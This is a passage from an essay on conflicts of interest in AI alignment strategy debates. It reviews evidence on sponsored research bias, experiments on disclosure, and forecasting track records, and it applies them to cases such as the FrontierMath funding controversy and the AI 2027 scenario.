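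The analysts may have sincerely believed in the companies they covered. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) tested this by comparing each analyst's recommendations with their forecasts of the company's earnings, since a sincere enthusiast should be too optimistic in both. Analysts at underwriting banks gave more positive recommendations than their rivals but lower earnings forecasts, and those with the most positive recommendations tended to have the most pessimistic forecasts.

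Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that some of the distortion was deliberate. Small investors took the recommendations literally, whereas large investors discounted them and followed the forecasts, which anyone can check once the company reports its earnings. The forecasts were biased too, but downwards, which helps the client because managers like to announce that they have beaten expectations. Someone who assumes that an interested source always exaggerates good news would adjust these forecasts in the wrong direction.

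Penalties seem to have reduced bias more than rules did. In 2003, twelve large banks settled with regulators over biased research, and new industry rules applied to all banks. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, reports that the bias then fell by as much as 81 percent at the twelve banks and was gone by the end of 2009. The remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, not from their replacements. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were still biased.

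Analysts can also favour firms they may work for later. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that analysts who cover banks began the year with more optimistic forecasts for banks that might later hire them, and ended it with more pessimistic ones, which are easier for the banks to beat. The analysts who did this most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Academics and independent evaluators who hope to work at Anthropic or OpenAI are in a similar position, and a declaration of current funding wouldn't reveal that hope.

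### What a favourable report is still worth

Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 doesn't by itself determine how much to discount a favourable study. The discount also depends on how often independent studies are favourable. Suppose that these are right 80 percent of the time, and that sponsorship makes a study favourable with probability *b* whatever the truth. Then b is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable conclusions, divided by the share of independent studies that are unfavourable. A favourable study from a sponsor is worth the following to a reader who starts at even odds:

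| Independent studies favourable | Sponsored studies favourable | b | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 0.15 | 2.6 | 72% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.34 | 1.8 | 65% | 44% |
| 70% | 94% | 0.79 | 1.15 | 53% | 10% |

An independent study would bring the reader to 80 percent. In the middle row, a sponsored study counts for less than half as much as an independent one, but two sponsored studies would still bring the reader to 77 percent if their errors were independent. In the bottom row, sponsored studies are so reliably favourable that another one would hardly change the reader's estimate. Some real fields are close to this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding.

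Oostrom's figures are better for this purpose because they include a base rate and compare the same drugs. A rise from 39 to 67 percent implies a b of 0.46. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a reader's confidence from 50 to 61 percent.

That calculation assumes that sponsors change the results. If they only hid results, they would have to leave out a little over two thirds of the trials that their drug didn't win to produce the same gap. A favourable published trial would then have a ratio of about 2.1 and take the reader to 68 percent. The discount is smaller because every published trial would be honest, and a reader with a list of all the trials, published or not, wouldn't need to apply one.

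Either way, this discount is much larger than the experiments implied, in which even the forensic experts' largest effect gave a b of only 0.14. A company that sponsors research can choose the questions, the rivals and which results to publish, but the forensic experts could only score the files they received.

### Who pays for AI research

Three 2025 studies of industry's role in AI research mostly measure affiliations, topics and citations. None gives a figure like Cochrane's for how often conclusions favour the funder.

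Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of language-processing papers with an industry author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 percent in 2022. They suggest comparing how papers with and without such authors present their findings, and how the same researchers publish before and after joining a company, but leave both comparisons to future work. The second would be especially useful because it could help separate the effect of the job from the views that led someone to take it.

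*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers at leading conferences became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funders and 2 percent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. The higher citation rates could be because companies pay for better research, or have more computing power and famous names. Either way, someone new to the field is likely to read a disproportionate amount of company-funded work.

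The best evidence of a lean towards backers concerns which questions researchers ask. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to what happens once people use them. By the end of the period studied, only the academics still paid attention to ethics and bias.

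Strauss and colleagues also say that companies "severely neglect" risks such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medical or financial settings. 4 percent of company papers covered these risks, but only 6 percent of academic papers did, so the numbers support a complaint about the whole field better than one about companies. Cochrane found the same gap between results and how they were described in drug studies. Strauss and colleagues have a stake too, because their project works on AI disclosure, has foundation funding, and recommends that companies give outsiders more data, though this doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

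The case for giving outside researchers more access to data is strong, because only the companies can see how millions of people use their systems and what goes wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Company scientists typically sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. When Facebook employees report that a measure against hate speech worked, outsiders can't tell whether other measures had failed first.

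Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta, Facebook's owner, of holding benefits and harms to different standards. In an internal study of well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for benefits, accepting them if the probability of chance alone producing so large an effect was below 0.1. In research with academics on the 2020 election, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. That probability was 0.015 before correcting for the many outcomes tested and 0.076 afterward, and the researchers treated the result as not significant.

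The contrast is striking but may have an innocent explanation, since such corrections are good practice in a study with many outcomes and different teams did the two pieces of work. The article makes an argument and illustrates it with examples, so it shows how a company could tilt the evidence but not how often companies do. Its examples also come mainly from social media, where the harms in dispute differ from those that worry alignment researchers.

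### From medicine to alignment strategy

Whether safety researchers should work at AI companies can't be tested in a randomised trial. A drug trial has a fixed outcome, a named comparison treatment and often a public registration, so a reviewer can judge whether the result was favourable and look for unpublished trials. Arguments about alignment strategy have none of these features. Someone arguing that interpretability deserves more money than governance, for example, chooses what to count as success, what to compare it with and how far into the future to look.

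Research on whether a drug is worth its price is a closer match to arguments about alignment strategy, because it relies on models full of debatable assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every study with a drug company sponsor found the company's statin cost-effective. A conclusion that predictable provides almost no support by itself, so a reader has to check the assumptions. Estimates of how much risk an alignment programme removes per dollar rely on at least as many assumptions.

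Reviews of existing evidence also leave a lot to the author's judgement. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry money. With so few reviews, the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 127. Readers could not have spotted the lean from quality ratings, since most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias.

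Sponsorship may bias alignment research less than medical research. A drug company loses a specific product if a trial fails, whereas an AI company can survive learning that one safety method doesn't work, and may want to know before relying on it. Its researchers may also fund interpretability because they have seen promising early results, just as drug companies pay for trials of their better drugs. These points apply more to technical findings than to claims about whether the company should exist.

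Psychotherapy trials are probably a better guide to bias in advocacy groups than drug company trials are. A MIRI researcher who argues for halting AI development has no product to sell, but like the inventor of a therapy, she has a theory, a reputation and colleagues who share her view. The psychotherapy trials show that such commitments can bias results even without a patent or shares. The trials can't provide a value of b for her, because her claim has no measured outcome comparable to a patient's recovery. A funder could still ask both her and an interpretability team at Anthropic what they would have published if their research had come out the other way.

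## Do audiences discount correctly once a stake is disclosed?

Journals, regulators and professional bodies mostly deal with conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. Disclosure protects audiences only if they then discount what they hear by about the right amount. Small investors took conflicted stock analysts at their word, which gives some reason to doubt that audiences do so. Disclosure can also change the advice people give.

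### Coins and houses

In the best-known test, described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggested value, and wrote down their own estimate. The closer their estimates were, the more they earned, up to $5.

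Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 above the jar's true value, which averaged $18.16. In one group with this conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained the adviser's incentive to the estimator. In the other, estimators knew nothing about it. All advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

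| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict about $7 more. Compared with the group whose advisers earned more for accuracy, suggestions in the hidden-conflict group were $3.68 higher and estimates were $2.60 higher, so estimators removed about 30 percent of the inflation. With disclosure, suggestions were $7.68 higher and estimates were $3.93 higher, so estimators removed about half of the inflation, which was twice as large.

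Disclosure clearly increased the estimators' errors, but the rise in their average estimate from $16.81 to $18.14 could have been due to chance. The jars were also a poor choice for this test, because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice pushed estimators towards the truth. After disclosure their average estimate was two cents off, but their individual estimates were less accurate, apparently because they were more scattered.

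Cain's team fixed this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. When advisers had no conflict, their suggestions averaged about $204,000 and the estimates about $203,000. The averages rose to about $236,000 and $221,000 when the conflict was hidden, and to about $255,000 and $230,000 when advisers had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators discounted significantly more after disclosure, and this time discounting brought them closer to the truth. But they again removed only about half of the inflation. They earned 87 cents a house, compared with $1.37 when the conflict was hidden.

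The participants received small payments and had little experience of the task. Cain warns against concluding that disclosure usually does harm, and expects it to help people, such as institutional investors, who deal with conflicted advisers often enough to know how much to discount their advice. Few readers of arguments about alignment strategy have had that kind of practice.

### How disclosure backfires

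Some advisers exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect from listeners, which psychologists call *strategic exaggeration*. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports a follow-up in which many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more. A smaller group exaggerated less because they thought a wary listener would ignore anything too extreme.

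Disclosure can also ease an adviser's conscience, an effect called *moral licensing*. In another follow-up, people judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. A researcher who starts an essay by saying she works at Anthropic may feel less obliged to present the case against working there, since she has warned her readers.

Listeners have trouble ignoring a number they have heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too low. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If an AI company tells an official that a testing law would delay its next model by ten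 months, his own estimate will probably be too close to ten months, even if he remembers who told him.

Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend one of two die rolls to a "chooser". Roll A was worth more than twice as much on average as roll B, but some advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked B. When these advisers recommended B, 52 percent of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent did if the adviser had disclosed it. Those who knew trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse, because refusing would have looked like an accusation.

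Far fewer choosers followed the bad advice when someone else secretly told them about the conflict. The pressure seems to come from the adviser and the chooser each knowing that the other knows about it. Someone reading an essay at home hardly feels that pressure, but a student might feel it when a mentor says over lunch, "I'm biased, but you should join us."

### Doctors and economists who discount

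Some audiences may discount too much. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American internists read summaries of trials of three fictitious drugs. The trials varied in rigour and funding source. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the internists were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), they marked down even large, well-designed trials. This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the internists, and NEJM Clinician pointed out that past events had given doctors reason to be sceptical.

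I think the internists were closer to right than Kesselheim's team allowed. Oostrom's figures for psychiatric drugs imply that a favourable trial sponsored by the drug's maker deserves between a third and a little over half the weight of an independent one. Much of that discount comes from trials that companies never published, and we can't learn about those from the rigour of a published trial. But a rigorous trial leaves a sponsor fewer ways to distort the result, so it should get a smaller discount than a sloppy one.

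Other doctors have barely reacted to the same information. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate the credibility of an invented trial from a summary, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.6 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.8 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence results. They found favourable results less credible than unfavourable ones, but company funding didn't widen the gap. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect.

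The difference may come from how much attention people paid to the funding. Kesselheim's internists knew that the study was about funding disclosures, while Tijdink's team hid the purpose of its study. Readers may therefore discount heavily when they are already thinking about conflicts of interest, but pass over the same disclosure in an ordinary article.

Barrios and colleagues drew attention to conflicts in much the same way. They asked economists and members of the American public how much they believed various research findings, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed their answer. Trust fell by 28 percent on average. Some people had presumably allowed for a possible conflict in their first answer, so that drop understates the full discount. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 39 percent less than the same paper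 without a conflict.

The amount of money made surprisingly little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37 percent and one of $1 million by 44 percent. Control over the research mattered more. If a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52 percent, but if it gave up that right, trust rose by 12 percent. Readers valued a paper only 13 percent less when its author had a long record of arguing for the same conclusion. That discount is probably too small, given how well psychotherapists' attachment to a theory predicts their results. It would favour both career critics of AI companies and career alignment researchers.

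Economists were also more lenient about conflicts of interest in their own field. Compared with finance specialists, economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving when an expert witness in an antitrust case wrote about antitrust, and less forgiving when a financial consultant wrote about trading. AI safety researchers may likewise be too lenient with colleagues who consult for AI companies.

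Surveys like this can't usually show whether people discount by the right amount, because nobody knows how biased the imaginary authors are. However, earlier research had found that central bank staff report larger benefits from the banks' own bond-buying than outsiders do. Barrios and colleagues put the size of that bias into their model and found that it justified a loss of trust similar to the one in their survey. This suggests that an attentive audience can discount by about the right amount on average, at least for employees of a public body.

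The discount looks smaller outside surveys. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work* examined citations and recommendations in medicine. Articles with disclosed conflicts received more citations, perhaps because companies work with prominent researchers. But when a journal's new policy led an author to disclose a conflict, citations to the same author's earlier article fell. According to Barrios and colleagues, disclosure also made experts 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to recommend an article to family doctors. They suspect the discount is smaller than in surveys because experts hesitate to snub powerful colleagues, though the experts may also have paid less attention to the disclosures than survey respondents do.

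### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works much better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who knew how many dots in a grid were filled in gave an estimate to someone who could see only a small part of it. When advisers earned more for an overestimate and could not avoid that conflict, disclosure backfired again. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 when the conflict was not disclosed.

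In the next experiment, advisers could choose instead to earn money only if the other person was accurate. The share who took the conflicted arrangement was 63 percent when nobody would find out, but only 33 percent when they had to disclose their choice. The share of people who got within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

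A third experiment made disclosure voluntary but told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Under this rule, 23 percent of advisers took the conflicted arrangement, compared with 16 percent under mandatory disclosure and 39 percent with no disclosure. As in the argument about sellers who hide facts, staying silent counted against advisers because people could see they had done so.

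In alignment, disclosure rules should therefore help most where people can easily avoid the stake. A professor who advises a government on AI can refuse a consulting fee from OpenAI, and an evaluator can turn down a seat on a company's advisory board. Someone who studies a company's unreleased models from the inside usually has to work there, so disclosure can only warn her audience.

A second opinion from someone without a conflict also helps. In an experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people who received only conflicted advice took it nearly at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. People who also received unconflicted advice gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only if they got both at the same time, each was accurately labeled, and the conflicted advice was obviously biased. A public debate between researchers from Anthropic and MIRI doesn't meet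 these conditions, because both sides have a stake.

In the die-roll experiments, people were less likely to follow bad advice when they chose in private or after a cooling-off period. Someone who hears a recruiting pitch can do both by going home and deciding the next week. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite evidence that disclosure works better when listeners can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback on their own mistakes, but they doubt that either is practical where bias is hard to identify. Regulators did punish biased stock analysts, but no regulator can fine a researcher for overrating her own agenda.

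### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Medicine has the most developed disclosure rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends a standard form on which every author lists their financial ties, and has called for detailed disclosure since 2009. Many authors still don't comply. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* examined 56 articles about a surgical implant, all published well after 2009. In 53 of them, at least one author had received industry money, and in 47 of those, authors left funding undeclared.

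The reviewers could find this out because American law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors in a public database. This is better than relying on authors' disclosure forms, because the recipient no longer decides what counts as relevant. AI companies could publish a similar list of the outside researchers, think tanks and evaluators they pay.

Almost all major economics journals have disclosure policies, according to Barrios and colleagues, but only 2 percent of the economists they surveyed thought their profession disclosed conflicts properly. That distrust harms honest authors, because readers can't tell an author who has no conflict from one who didn't disclose a conflict. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required authors to declare who funded their work and any related financial interests. But most arguments about alignment strategy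 appear in blog posts, podcasts and open letters, where no editor asks for these disclosures.

*Recusal*, stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, goes further than disclosure. American federal officials may not take part in decisions that would affect their own finances or a spouse's. They can also sell the asset that causes the conflict (divestment), and the law lets some of them postpone the tax on the gain so that the rule doesn't penalise them. Divestment removes a financial stake, but not one that comes from a marriage or a reputation. Recusal suits decisions better than arguments, because recusing oneself from an argument means saying nothing, and the audience then loses whatever the speaker knows.

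### Three cases from AI

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky tried to separate his arguments from decisions about grants. He had overseen grantmaking at Open Philanthropy but by then was doing little of it. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because people were still unsure how much he influenced grants, which was a particular problem given his marriage to Anthropic's president. His new job gave him no authority over grants, but he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a while, so the separation was incomplete. He told readers to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest when reading his arguments.

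Karnofsky also told his audience that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all, and that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. This is more useful than only disclosing a conflict, but whether his proposals go against his stake depends on what they are compared with. He was working on "red lines", under which a company that finds certain dangerous capabilities in its models must have protections in place or pause. Such rules would cost Anthropic more than having no rules, but far less than the immediate pause that one commenter urged him to support.

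He joined Anthropic less than a year later. Nothing in his 2024 statement suggests that he expected to, and his marriage had already given readers reason to discount what he said about the company. But his move shows a limit of disclosure, since people can declare only the stakes they have at the time.

In the second case, a funder prevented disclosure. Epoch AI, a research group, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent of them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch's associate director apologised and said that the contract with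 OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* puts the number of mathematicians at more than 60.

OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems mattered more than its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. That access could have helped OpenAI improve its score, even indirectly. A reader who knew only about the funding might instead have suspected that Epoch made the problems too easy. Late disclosure doesn't show that the access helped, but the 50 problems Epoch held back allow a direct test, because a model that had benefited from the solutions should do worse on those.

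Epoch AI now lists large donations on its *Support Us* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This is good practice, but a list of donations need not include work that a company commissions, as OpenAI did. Mathematicians asked to contribute to a benchmark should find out who will see their problems as well as who is paying.

The third case is a policy paper published during a dispute over a California AI safety bill. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments need strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that commit them heavily. The paper listed its 17 authors under universities and research institutes. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 also had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation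 might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together AI and World Labs.

In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the paper gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that this still didn't disclose the conflicts. They were right, because a reader who knows only that "several" authors have other affiliations can't tell whether they advise a charity or run a company. In July 2025, all 17 authors and three new co-authors published a longer article that named individual ties. It listed company roles for at least seven of the original authors, including four whom Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, though some of those roles may have begun after 2024.

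The omission doesn't refute the paper, but readers had to take on trust much of its judgement that the existing evidence was too thin for strict rules. A company facing regulation benefits from that judgement. Casper and colleagues want governments to regulate sooner, so they had a reason to look for conflicts of interest on the other side. But their accusation was easy to check, and the later article confirmed much of it.

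### What to disclose with a strategy argument

Most disclosures name an employer or a funder and stop there. Someone who wants to know how far to discount an argument about alignment strategy needs to know several other things:

- *Which answer the speaker benefits from, and compared with what.* Karnofsky's case shows that a policy can hurt a company compared with one alternative and help it compared with another.
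- *Roughly how much is at stake, including things other than money.* A book, a public pledge or ten years spent on one research agenda belongs here, because audiences barely discount for these unprompted.
- *Whether the view came before the stake.* A link to something the speaker wrote before taking the job is better than her recollection.
- *Who could change or block the text.* Readers care about this more than about the size of a fee, and with good reason.
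- *What relevant evidence the speaker has seen but can't share.* Readers can then allow for the gap, even if they can't fill it.

The disclosure should appear next to the claim it affects, where readers will notice it. If someone makes the argument in person, the host or organiser should disclose the speaker's stake, and nobody should ask the audience to decide on the spot.

An Anthropic researcher who urges others to join the company might disclose that she has worked there for three years and that most of her savings are in its shares. She might link to a post she wrote before she was hired, in which she was undecided about such jobs. She might also say that the company's lawyers read her essay and removed one example, and that two colleagues left because they thought the team had no influence on releases. A reader could then look up the old post and ask the two colleagues why they left.

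## What does a forecasting record reveal about an interested source?

Anyone can check a speaker's dated forecasts against what happened, which leaves less need to guess at her motives. Suppose an AI company employee has put probabilities on a hundred events, and those she called 90 percent likely happened 60 percent of the time. A listener can then treat her "90 percent" as 60 percent on similar questions, without deciding whether her shares, her friends or plain overconfidence caused the error.

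### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then over n questions:

Brier score = sum of (p − o)² ÷ n

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company and an outside critic each forecast four events concerning the company's next model:

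| Event | Happened? | Engineer | Squared error | Critic | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It beats every rival on a coding test | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| It goes on sale before July | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Outsiders get past its safeguards within a week | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A safety finding delays its release | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.30 | | 0.11 |

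The engineer did worse overall than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. But she did much better than the critic on the first two questions, which were about what the model could do and when. Her two large errors were both about safety, and both were in her employer's favor. The overall scores don't show this difference between her capability and safety forecasts.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day has perfect calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

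The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, 0.25 if she says 90 percent, and 0.30 if she says 100 percent. But the penalty for exaggerating is small, and a speaker who gains enough from a dramatic number may accept it.

Four questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. If the gap between two people's squared errors typically varies by 0.25 from one question to the next, it takes about 280 independent questions to clearly detect a real difference of 0.03 in their average scores. Hardly anyone who argues about alignment strategy has a record that long.

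### Famous experts and skilled amateurs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War that he wondered what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate.

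Fame and a favourite theory are both stakes, so these results give some reason to discount well-known advocates on every side of the AI debate. Tetlock also found that experts whose forecasts failed often said they had been nearly right, or right but early.

He and Barbara Mellers later ran a team in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, and found that a small group of volunteers did consistently better than the rest. They called these people *superforecasters*. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

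### The tournament on existential risk

Tetlock co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts in fields related to existential risk, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, a gap that months of argument did little to close.

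By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
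| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, and multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65. That figure overstates the evidence, because all four surprises had the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models.

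The climate questions make the experts' success look less impressive. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Someone who always overestimates progress in her own field will seem to be a good forecaster when the field happens to move fast.

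Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to trust panels over any one famous forecaster.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-run views to believe, as the organisers had hoped it would. This counts against claims that good forecasters think AI is safe, or that they think it is dangerous. But only 38 questions had been resolved, so a modest link could still exist.

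Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of both the institute and research on AI risk. The institute still reported that superforecasters thought extinction from AI about eight times less likely than experts did, which hardly suited that funder. This is a good sign that the institute reports what it finds, though a funder can still influence which questions researchers ask.

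### What the expert panel now expects

The institute also runs a panel that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public to find out what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Since the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' caution about AI has largely disappeared. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

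Both groups still seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. They expected AI to manage tasks that take people about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked in May and June about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2 percent chance if progress is slow. Experts gave a 62 percent chance, and superforecasters 70 percent, that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion.

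The survey that followed, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 1.1 million fewer people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Few of these forecasts will resolve soon, so for now they show only what informed people believe.

### Scoring people who argue about strategy

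In October 2026, Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters had underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the finding favors his earlier view, but he also lists his own misses. For example, he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

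Forecasters did better on some shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

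*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast by people with a strategy to promote. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its authors called 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since campaigned for slower development, so fast progress would improve their reputation.

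In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario and found measurable progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Other ways of averaging the predictions would have given 75 or 84 percent, and they explained why they preferred the less flattering figure. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress on one measure was at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph, but 104 percent of the pace in the model behind it. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had raised their overall estimate to 70 to 90 percent.

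That update also shows how to use figures from an interested source. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, whereas a METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues expected the staff to exaggerate. But if they exaggerate by a constant factor, that factor cancels out of the growth rate of the speed-up, so the trend in their answers can be useful even if the level is wrong.

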